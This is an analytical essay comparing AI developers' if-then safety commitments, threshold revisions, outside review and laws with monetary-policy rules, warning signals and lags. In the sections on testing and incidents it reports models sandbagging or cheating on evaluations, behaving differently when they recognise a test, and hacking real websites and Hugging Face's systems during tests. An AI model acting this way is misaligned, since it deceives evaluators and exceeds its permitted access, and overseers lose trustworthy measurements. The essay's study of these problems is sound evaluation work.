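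The old promise was time-inconsistent in another way. Many of its benefits came early, when it reassured the public and encouraged other companies to write similar policies. It may also have helped with hiring, since Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. The largest drawback, a pause, would have come years later. Karnofsky says the rewrite came mainly from learning about design flaws, but some of the problems were foreseeable. He writes that even when he first promoted such policies, he thought protecting weights from states would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He expected companies to start working towards it and "figure something out" later.

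A calculation (an inference, not taken from either literature) shows how this pressure lengthens the recognition lag. Let C be the cost to the company of the promised response, and H the damage it would suffer if it failed to respond to a real danger. The company has an interest in declaring the threshold crossed only when it believes the probability of a crossing is above C/H. Suppose that H is 100 and that the evidence raises this probability by 10 percentage points a month, starting from zero. If the response is a better filter that costs 10, the company declares after one month. If the response is a pause that costs 70, it declares after seven. In the earlier example, where models gained 2 points a month, those six extra months would lower the highest safe trigger from 48 to 36. Managers can cause this delay without lying, by asking for one more test whenever a result is unwelcome.

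H also includes only the damage the company itself would bear. A catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so a company acting in its own interest waits longer than those people would want.

A company can also avoid a threshold by changing its definition. In August 2026, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wanted developers to honour thresholds even then. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research three times in 2026:

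- In February it removed the lower of two levels, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier it had said that this level was becoming hard to rule out.
- In April it specified that the remaining level meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not doubling the productivity of researchers.
- In July it excluded the case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing down.

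Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and Karnofsky had spent a year pressing for the February rewrite. The July change is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. But all three changes either made the threshold harder to reach or removed a reading under which it was easier to reach, at a time when models were getting close to it. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold because it had learned something or because it wanted to avoid reaching it.

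Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on 10 November, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and did not think that its newest released model had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom. Karnofsky's theory predicts something like this, because crossing the threshold no longer required a pause. But faster AI progress and the risk of lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus could also explain the declaration.

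If crossing a threshold places no burden on a company, it has no reason to hide the crossing, but knowing about it makes nobody much safer. A series of thresholds with increasingly burdensome responses would reduce the temptation to hide each crossing while keeping the strongest response available.

### Outside review

A reviewer with no stake in the result can challenge a company that is slow to reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR did this twice in 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

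The August review concerned a number very close to a threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI had sped up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2, the level at which its threshold would apply. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, which is 1.5 percent below 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

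Without METR, the public would have known only that the factor was below 2. But readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where the missing material mattered.

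Review also takes time. METR published its findings on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. Four days later, Anthropic published its safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Evaluators who work inside the company could shorten the delay by seeing results as they arrive. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some, and that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

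Mandatory review also has a gap. Anthropic must obtain a review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. In November the company declared the threshold met based on what it expected, without naming a model that had crossed it, so the requirement, read literally, may still not apply. The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review itself, which it has been able to do since April.

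### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can also promise to be careful only if its rivals are. Version 3.4 contains three such pledges. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good. Third, if one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

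These pledges reduce the temptation to break a promise, because Anthropic never has to fall behind a reckless rival. For the same reason, one reckless rival close to the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay.

The gold standard contained a similar exception. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed in 1821 at the old price. Michael Bordo and Kydland argued in 1995 that a country could make such an exception without losing trust if everyone could see the emergency and the government had not created it as an excuse. People could see a war, but they can't see how capable a competitor's unreleased model is or how well the competitor guards it. Karnofsky accepts this, and says the pledges signal intentions without solving the coordination problem. He thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are fairly small.

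A competitor could make the pledges more useful by letting a common evaluator inspect its models and safeguards. Anthropic would then have the evidence its conditions require without seeing the competitor's secrets.

### What the law enforces

Laws can attach penalties to a broken promise even when nobody outside the company is paying attention. Three laws have turned safety policies like Anthropic's into legal duties.

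California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with these duties.

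New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act has more force. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce their risks, and most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to proceed when a model fails them. They also have to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, so the code uses forecasts as well as triggers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

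In all three places, the developer still writes most of the promise. This can weaken promises, since a careful lawyer will advise a company against legally binding commitments it might regret. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore enforces only the current promise and does little to stop a company from moving a threshold it is about to reach. A notice period would help. If a weaker threshold could take effect only after a delay as long as the total lag, say six months, a developer would have to start building the safeguards that the old threshold requires before it could use the new one.

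## How late the warning comes, and how reliable it is

Announced triggers depend more on the quality of the warning than the other three answers do. A steady pace requires no warning, officials who use judgement can discount a figure they distrust, and forecasters can combine many readings. A trigger turns one reading into action, so if that reading is late or wrong, the response will be too.

To measure how late and how wrong the readings can be, economists have compared the figures officials had on the day of each decision (real-time data) with the figures for the same months after years of revision.

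### What the Fed could see in the 1970s

Athanasios Orphanides, the critic of the Fed's 2020 promise, did much of the early work with this method. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1998), he calculated what the Taylor rule would have recommended from the data available at the time, and then from revised data. The two sets of recommendations differed considerably, and the recommendation for a quarter was still changing substantially a year later. Studies that tested the rule on revised data therefore assumed officials had information they didn't have at the time.

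The output gap is the rule's weakest input, because nobody can observe what an economy could produce. Economists estimate it by fitting a trend to past output. US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but official estimates were still based on something close to the old trend. In 1975 they put output more than 10 percent below what the economy could produce. Economists now think the shortfall was probably about half that.

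An error of this size builds up easily. If an economy's potential growth falls from 4 to 3 percent a year and nobody notices, the estimated output gap is wrong by about 5 points after five years. The output gap has a weight of one half in the Taylor rule, so the resulting policy rate is 2.5 points too low.

Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, applied the Taylor rule to the data that the Commerce Department published during the 1970s. The resulting interest rates were similar to the ones the Fed chose, and US inflation passed 12 percent in 1974 and 14 percent in 1980. A central bank that had followed the rule might therefore have had much the same inflation.

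Taylor objected that serious analysts already distrusted the official estimates of the gap. In *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) examined the question using research published in the 1970s on how low unemployment could safely go. They pointed out that the answer still mattered in 2009, because if the rule would have prescribed the policy behind the Great Inflation, it was a poor guide for the Fed as it withdrew its emergency measures. If Taylor is right, a careful committee could have done better than the official figures allowed. But it would have had to pick the right estimate at the time, which a mechanical rule can't do.

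Orphanides and Simon van Norden also looked at the output gap on its own. They found that later revisions were about as large as the gap itself and that the errors lasted a long time. Estimates were most biased around turning points in the business cycle, when a policy mistake does the most damage. Revisions to the published data caused some of the error, but most of it came from estimating a trend at the end of a series. When output drops, economists have to see what happens next to tell whether the economy has fallen below its trend or the trend itself has changed, so faster statistics would not solve the problem.

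Officials also cannot correct the estimates by subtracting the usual error. In *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, Grigoli, Herman and colleagues studied output gap estimates by the International Monetary Fund's country teams. They found that the teams tended to overestimate spare capacity, especially in recessions, that the estimates stayed uncertain for several years, and that only a small share of the revisions was predictable.

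An error that persists from quarter to quarter distorts estimates of the gap's level more than estimates of its change. If officials put the gap at −7 percent in one quarter and −6 in the next, when the truth is −2 and −1, they have the level badly wrong but the change exactly right. Partly for this reason, Orphanides came to favour rules that respond to growth and to changes in the gap. In *The quest for prosperity without inflation*, Orphanides (2003) plotted both the gap and its change as officials saw them from 1966 on, next to the data available at the end of 1994. In the same way, AI tests that underrate every model by a similar amount can still show how fast models are improving, but not how close the newest model is to a threshold.

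### Recession dates and the Sahm rule

Economists can take a year to confirm that a recession has begun. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the official dates of US recessions. On 1 December 2008 it announced that a recession had started in December 2007. For the six recessions that began between 1980 and 2020, the announcement came about four months to a year after the start.

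The committee is deliberately slow so that it won't have to change its dates, and nobody uses them to set interest rates. The Fed had already cut its policy rate from 5.25 to 1 percent before the announcement. But the figures that came out sooner were badly wrong. The government first estimated that output shrank at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised this to more than 8 percent.

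Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Fed, wanted a signal quick enough for the government to send people money automatically at the start of a recession. Under the rule she proposed in 2019, a recession has begun when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the previous year. Averaging prevents one odd month from setting off the signal, but it also delays a true signal.

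In the revised figures, the rule identifies every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start, and gives no false alarms before 2024. It had signalled the 2007 recession by early June 2008, about six months before the NBER announced it.

In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3 percent. The three-month average was 4.13 percent, up from a low of 3.6 percent a year earlier, which was just enough to trigger the signal. Share prices fell sharply within days, partly for other reasons. But the economy kept growing, and by September unemployment was down to 4.1 percent. Sahm had warned that the signal might be false because immigration had added many job seekers. Unemployment had risen without many layoffs. A change in the number of people looking for work had also affected the rate in 2013 and 2014, when it fell partly because people stopped looking.

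The rule's long record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sahm chose the half-point threshold knowing when the earlier recessions had happened. Since 2019 the rule has been right once, in the spring of 2020, when the recession was already obvious, and wrong once. Sahm had seven recessions to work with, but a developer that sets a trigger for when a model can help with biological weapons has no past catastrophes to check it against.

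### Quick tests and slow trials for weapons

By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

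Even a shorter trial can be inconclusive. In one that Anthropic described in its February Risk Report, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold for stricter safeguards at 2.8 times. But the 63 percent had a margin of 13 points either way, or from 2 to 3 times the internet group's score, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above the threshold. All the plans also contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty.

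Opus 4 came out in May 2025. Nine months later, Anthropic still cited this trial in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the company reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might need only lighter safeguards. That is a sensible use of money, since the stronger models already have the stricter safeguards, but it means nobody has measured in the same way how much more capable those models have become.

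For new weapons worse than any that exist, quick and slow tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on creative biology questions on which people with doctorates scored 0.14. But when experts used the model in a longer planning exercise, their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considers an average of 1.8 or more enough to rule out the danger. The longer exercise deserves more weight because it is closer to the real task.

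By June, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on a later version, Mythos 5.1. It objected that Anthropic relied mostly on tests with human experts, which involve few people and can go out of date before the next round. The latest automated test it knew of for this threshold was from May.

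How often a developer tests also affects the recognition lag. One of Anthropic's three-monthly rounds in 2024 finished three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out what the model could do. Anthropic thought the delay had produced better tests, and moved to a six-month interval. If a capability is equally likely to appear at any moment between tests, the longer interval raises the average wait for the next round from six weeks to three months.

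### Noticing that AI research has sped up

The evidence about automated research was just as mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613 on an internal set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 threshold that the test's designer had chosen by judgement. At that threshold, the test could no longer rule out that the model could replace such a researcher. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model would probably be able to do such a job within three months if it had better tools. None thought so, mainly because it couldn't manage a vague task for a week. Their guesses at how much it raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

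Anthropic gave more weight to the staff survey. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field. Testers get much better evidence after a release, but by then users already have access to any dangerous capabilities the model has.

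METR also pointed out, in the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. A developer that only asks whether a model can replace its researchers might miss the speedup.

Anthropic's August report included a new test made from problems that its staff had already solved. Its strongest internal model, Model 2, found the cause of 62.8 percent of them. The company takes 85 percent as the level at which a model could fully replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and that Mythos 5, a later model, scored 50.3 percent. Because scores can fall from one generation to the next, they are only a rough guide to how far models are from the 85 percent level.

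The pace of progress proved even harder to judge. In February Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. By August it was discussing a speed-up in 2025 and was fairly confident that AI had not caused it. Zinner compared the company's stock-market filings that autumn. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. It said much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

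On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. METR said that much of the unpublished evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, less than nine months after it had estimated that progress was steady.

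Detecting a doubling in the rate of progress looks like the problem that Orphanides and van Norden found, though the comparison is an inference. The doubling is a bend at the end of a trend, and one strong model could be the start of a steeper trend or just a good model. Suppose a capability index rises by one point a month, each monthly reading has an error with a standard deviation of two points, and the pace then doubles. A developer fits a line to the readings since the change and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The developer has a 30 percent chance of detecting the doubling after four readings, about 67 percent after six, and about 94 percent after eight. In practice detection would take longer, because nobody would know when the change began or exactly how fast progress was before.

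### How Anthropic's ratings changed

Anthropic's two 2026 Risk Reports rate four dangers in words. The August ratings appear in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), a commentary by rud.is (2026) and Mowshowitz's review.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that act against their developer's intentions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
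| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Mowshowitz notes that "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions, so readers can't tell how large these changes are. The top rating rose mainly because of cybersecurity incidents, but rud.is points out that cyberattacks are not among the four dangers and have no threshold of their own. Anthropic learned about the first danger from events it had not been rating.

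In the same chapter of the August report, Anthropic also changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", much as statisticians revise old output figures. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors judge its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages with the models there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone had used the gap to work on a weapon. But it overestimated its safeguards for eleven months, and no test of a model's abilities could have corrected the mistake.

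### Tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability

Output gap estimates can be wrong in either direction, but tests of what a model can do are more likely to underestimate it, because a model can fail a task that it could do with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

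Testers may also have the wrong version of the model. In 2026 some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, because it seemed no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of the published results came from an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. A developer that tests partway through training to save time can likewise underestimate the finished model.

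A model might even do badly on a test on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this before its release. METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI filled in a checklist about anything that might make the results misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, though it caught the model cheating many times. It expected the approach to need considerable further work as models improved. The check also depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer.

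Better testing can therefore raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. If a developer changes its methods between two rounds of testing, the difference between the scores partly reflects the new methods. Relying on changes in scores rather than their levels then no longer works, so the developer should run the old method alongside the new one at least once.

### Models that recognise a test

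AI tests are also open to an error that has no parallel in economics, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, and Opus 4.6 did so about as often as its predecessor. Anthropic found that this awareness had a moderate effect on behaviour, mainly on whether the model complied with harmful requests. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its Risk Report that such awareness might be more common than it believed.

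A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual and look too safe, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that it may also behave worse and look too dangerous. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had open access to the internet by mistake, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. Mowshowitz stresses that Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's incident. Anthropic then recreated the incidents in simulations. The models again took harmful actions, but in every case only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for the real world.

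Test awareness also makes it harder to compare models. If a new model did less harm than an old one in the same simulation, but more often wrote that it was in a test, the developer couldn't tell how much safer the new model was.

If a model can tell it is being tested, that matters most for tests of how it will behave. In tests of what it can do, a high score still counts, because a model can't fake knowledge it lacks, and only a low score becomes doubtful. If-then commitments mostly concern abilities, so the problem affects their triggers less, but a developer that relies on a model's good behaviour to limit a danger can't ignore it.

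### Missed warnings and false alarms

If a developer lowers the trigger, it will miss fewer dangerous models but respond to more harmless ones. Suppose it tests 100 models, of which 10 have a dangerous capability. Harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Harmless models flagged (of 90) |
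|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 2 |
| 60 | About 2 | 14 |
| 50 | Almost none | 45 |

The best trigger depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If it is less than about four times as bad, a trigger of 70 is the best of the three. If it is more than about 23 times as bad, 50 is best. Missing a weapons capability is probably far more than 23 times as bad, which supports Anthropic's practice of acting when it can no longer rule the danger out. But with a trigger of 50, more than four in five alarms are false, and staff who see this may stop taking them seriously.

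A more accurate test makes the choice much easier. If the developer halves the standard deviation to 5, a trigger of 60 misses almost no dangerous models and flags only two harmless ones. But more accurate tests usually take longer. Models keep improving during a six-month trial, so the result describes a model that the company has already replaced.

A natural compromise is to run a quick test with a low trigger, then check each alarm with a slower, more accurate test. This removes many false alarms, but only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If the same staff underestimate the model in the same way in both tests, the second test mostly adds delay.

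### Signals that come first and signals that only confirm

Economists classify statistics by when they change relative to the economy. Building permits and new claims for unemployment benefit tend to change before the rest of the economy. The unemployment rate mostly reflects what has already happened, so even a good Sahm signal arrives after a recession has begun. Evidence about AI can be classified the same way, though nobody has yet tested such a classification against many cases.

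| Signal | When it arrives | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and pretraining loss | During training | An early sign of general progress, only loosely related to any one danger |
| Quick question sets | Within days | A low score is good evidence of safety if the testers tried hard; a high score proves little |
| Real research problems from inside the company | Before models can do whole jobs | A rough measure of the distance left |
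| Trials with people | After weeks or months | The strongest evidence about an ability, often for a model that is no longer the newest |
| The trend in capability across several models | Months after the research that produced them | Confirms that progress has sped up |
| Incidents and reports from users | After the model is in use | Confirms a danger, or reveals one that nobody was testing for |

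Early signals become less useful once models answer nearly all the questions in a test set, because the scores stop showing how much the newest model has improved. According to rud.is, this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability by August. Developers therefore need harder tests ready before the old ones reach this point. In its review of the February report, METR also asked Anthropic for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

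Whether a signal is early also depends on the danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of progress. Crossing it confirms that research has already sped up, and the company recognised past accelerations only in hindsight. But Anthropic worries most about a far steeper rise, in which AI improves itself so quickly that one year's progress is equivalent to at least a thousandfold increase in computing power. Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of that danger, and METR also calls it an "early warning threshold". The warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act before the steeper rise, and nobody has seen such a rise follow a doubling.

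## How long decisions and their effects take

Once officials trust a warning, they still have to decide what to do and then wait for their decision to take effect. Economists have studied that wait, called the effect lag, for decades, and their estimates still differ by years. There is much less evidence for AI. In the few cases with known dates, safeguards took from a few weeks to more than a year to complete, and others have no known completion date.

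### Twenty-nine months on average

The broadest evidence on monetary policy comes from *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havránek and Rusnák, 2012), which collected 198 estimates from 67 published studies of 30 countries. Each estimate gives the number of months between a rise in the policy rate and the point at which prices are furthest below where they would otherwise have been. The average was 29 months after correcting for methods that many economists consider faulty. A one-percentage-point rise lowered prices by 0.9 percent on average at the point of greatest effect.

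All 67 studies use vector autoregression, a set of equations in which output, prices and the policy rate each depend on the recent values of all three, and often of other variables too. The equation for the policy rate shows what the central bank would normally have done. Economists treat any difference from that as a surprise, and use the equations to trace how a surprise rise of one percentage point affects prices, month by month. They study surprises because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so a plain comparison would show high rates followed by high inflation, as if the rates had caused it.

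Lags are long when measured from a rate rise to the point where prices are lowest relative to their normal path. By then, the rate rise has finished pushing inflation down, so its strongest effect on inflation came earlier.

The average also combines two different kinds of result. In 100 of the estimates, prices fell and then levelled off or recovered, reaching their lowest point after 18 months on average. In the other 98, prices were still falling when the study's graph ended, at most five years after the rise. Havránek and Rusnák used the last month on the graph as the lag for these, which gave an average of 49 months. They note that a fall that doesn't level off can be a sign of a problem with the model, so the 18-month figure may be closer to the truth. It also fits central banks' assumptions, since most of those with an inflation target plan 12 to 24 months ahead.

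| Large developed economies | Months | New EU members | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 27 | Slovakia | 11 |
| Germany | 33 | Czech Republic | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 40 | Slovenia | 18 |
| United States | 42 | Hungary | 18 |
| Euro area | 48 | Poland | 19 |
| France | 51 | | |
| Japan | 51 | | |

*Average months until a rate rise has its largest effect on prices, before any correction for method.*

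Lags ran from about 25 to 50 months in the large developed economies and from 10 to 20 months in the post-transition economies (formerly communist countries that had recently joined the EU). Financial development explained this difference better than any other country characteristic. Havránek and Rusnák suggest that banks in highly developed financial systems have more ways to protect themselves against unexpected changes in interest rates, which delays the effect on everyone else.

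The estimates have a standard deviation of 19 months. Some of that spread comes from the researchers' choices rather than from the economy. For example, studies that used monthly data found shorter lags than studies that used quarterly data. The true lag therefore probably varies less than the estimates do. But officials have to plan with the estimates they have, and these can differ even for the same region. Michael Ehrmann put the lag at two to eight quarters for most of the 13 European countries he studied, while Benoît Mojon and Gert Peersman put it at 16 to 20 quarters.

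### Have the lags become shorter?

The typical study in the review used data from 1980 to 2002, and the Fed only began to announce its rate decisions in 1994. Today it signals them months ahead. Waller (2026) notes in *Two thoughts on the transmission of monetary policy* that the yield on two-year government bonds rose by nearly two percentage points between the Fed's signal in September 2021 and mid-February 2022, about a month before the Fed began its last round of rises. Waller thinks the early signal cut about six months from the usual lag of 12 to 24 months.

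Six months also passed between the signal and the first rate rise, so the economy may have responded no faster than before. The lag may look shorter only because people count it from the vote instead of the signal. Announcements help only if officials know early enough what to announce. Waller agrees that the Fed's September 2020 promise was too rigid and delayed the rate rises.

Waller also argues that large changes work faster than small ones. Most economic models are linear, so in them doubling a rate rise doubles its effect but doesn't change its timing. But in practice people tend to ignore small changes and react to large ones. If big shocks lead firms to review their prices more often, a rate rise will affect those prices sooner.

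Scott Sumner, an economist who writes for Econlib, made a more basic objection in November 2022, which is that many people count the lag from the wrong moment. Suppose a central bank raises its rate by 1 point a year, while the neutral rate rises by 1.1 points a year because people expect ever more inflation. After 100 years the bank has raised its rate by 100 points but fallen 10 points further behind the neutral rate. Then it raises the rate sharply and inflation collapses. The bank tightened policy only with that sharp rise, so the lag should be counted from then and not from the first rise a century earlier.

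When a change in policy is large enough to date with confidence, Sumner says, the effect seems almost immediate. The dollar began to fall in April 1933, and total spending in the United States was 23.7 percent higher in the third quarter of that year than in the first. (The government had also just reopened the banks, so the cheaper dollar may not deserve all the credit.)

Sumner's argument works well against commentators who measure the lag from the first rate rise. It works less well against the studies that Havránek and Rusnák reviewed, because those compare prices with what they would have been without the policy surprise. A central bank that has fallen behind does not in itself make the lag estimated this way longer.

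The rate rises of 2022 and 2023 should have been a good test, because they were large, fast and well announced. The Fed raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and had fallen to 3 percent a year later. Unemployment was 3.6 percent in both months, though many economists had expected it to rise sharply. Waller's explanation is that employers could cut vacancies instead of staff, because in early 2022 there were two vacancies for every unemployed worker, which had never happened before.

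Inflation fell too fast for the older estimates to explain. If each percentage point rise in interest rates lowers prices by 0.9 percent after 29 months, then 5.25 points lower them by about 4.7 percent, which takes roughly 2 points a year off inflation. Inflation actually fell by 6 points in one year, and most of the rate rises came during that year. This is a rough check, because the estimates describe isolated surprises and most of these rises were expected. Either interest rates worked much faster and more strongly than before, or most of the fall came from cheaper energy and recovering supply chains. Energy and supply chains must explain at least the start of the fall, because inflation peaked only three months after the first rise, when the policy rate was still below 2 percent and, by Sumner's reckoning, still stimulating the economy.

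Unemployment later rose from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.3 percent in July 2024, which could be evidence of long lags, although immigration explains part of the increase. The episode shows that inflation can fall quickly without a recession, but the length of the lag remains about as uncertain as it was before.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

AI developers have nothing like 67 studies to draw on, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each published enough dates to reconstruct one response.

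Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The company announced the ASL-3 safeguards promised in that policy on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The work took only part of those 20 months. The earliest clear evidence of it is in Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), from 20 May 2024. By then three teams were developing the ASL-3 standard, and about 8 percent of the company's employees worked on security or related areas. In October 2024 Anthropic was still building the filters against misuse, but many of the security measures were already in place.

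The decision to switch on the safeguards came later still. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was well below the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, the company decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests showed they were required. It expected to need practice and wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary.

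The effect lag was therefore about three months, at least a year or at most 20 months, depending on the starting point. Sumner's warning applies here too. Anthropic needed only three months after the formal decision because it had already been building for nine months or more. A developer that waited for a worrying test result before starting to build, and allowed three months for the work, would very probably be late.

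Much of the work was organisational. The security programme added more than 100 new controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. If an attacker could move only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would take 100 days, which would give the company time to notice. Another requires a second person to approve each request for access to the weights. Anthropic expected such measures to change every aspect of its employees' daily work. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the work on the filters. Staff had to build them into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, answer customers whose legitimate requests they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners to run the same filters on their own platforms. These tasks fell to people in different departments with different priorities, and hiring more researchers is not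 enough to finish them faster.

The end of the effect lag is also hard to date. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic changed its policy so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says that some people at the company had thought the standard covered even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, and that meeting it would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but the change shortened the effect lag partly by relaxing the requirement. The filters did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026, so the full effect came at least eleven months after the activation.

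### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI moved much faster in August 2026. In July, its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company found out a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. A separate finding about Astra, a model not involved in the incident, led to a second round of measures.

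| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | After a few days of tests, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | It announces this, tightens security, and pauses Astra work that does not meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still waiting to move to safer systems, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run is on hold |
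| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It publishes Astra's safety documentation and releases the model to some organisations |
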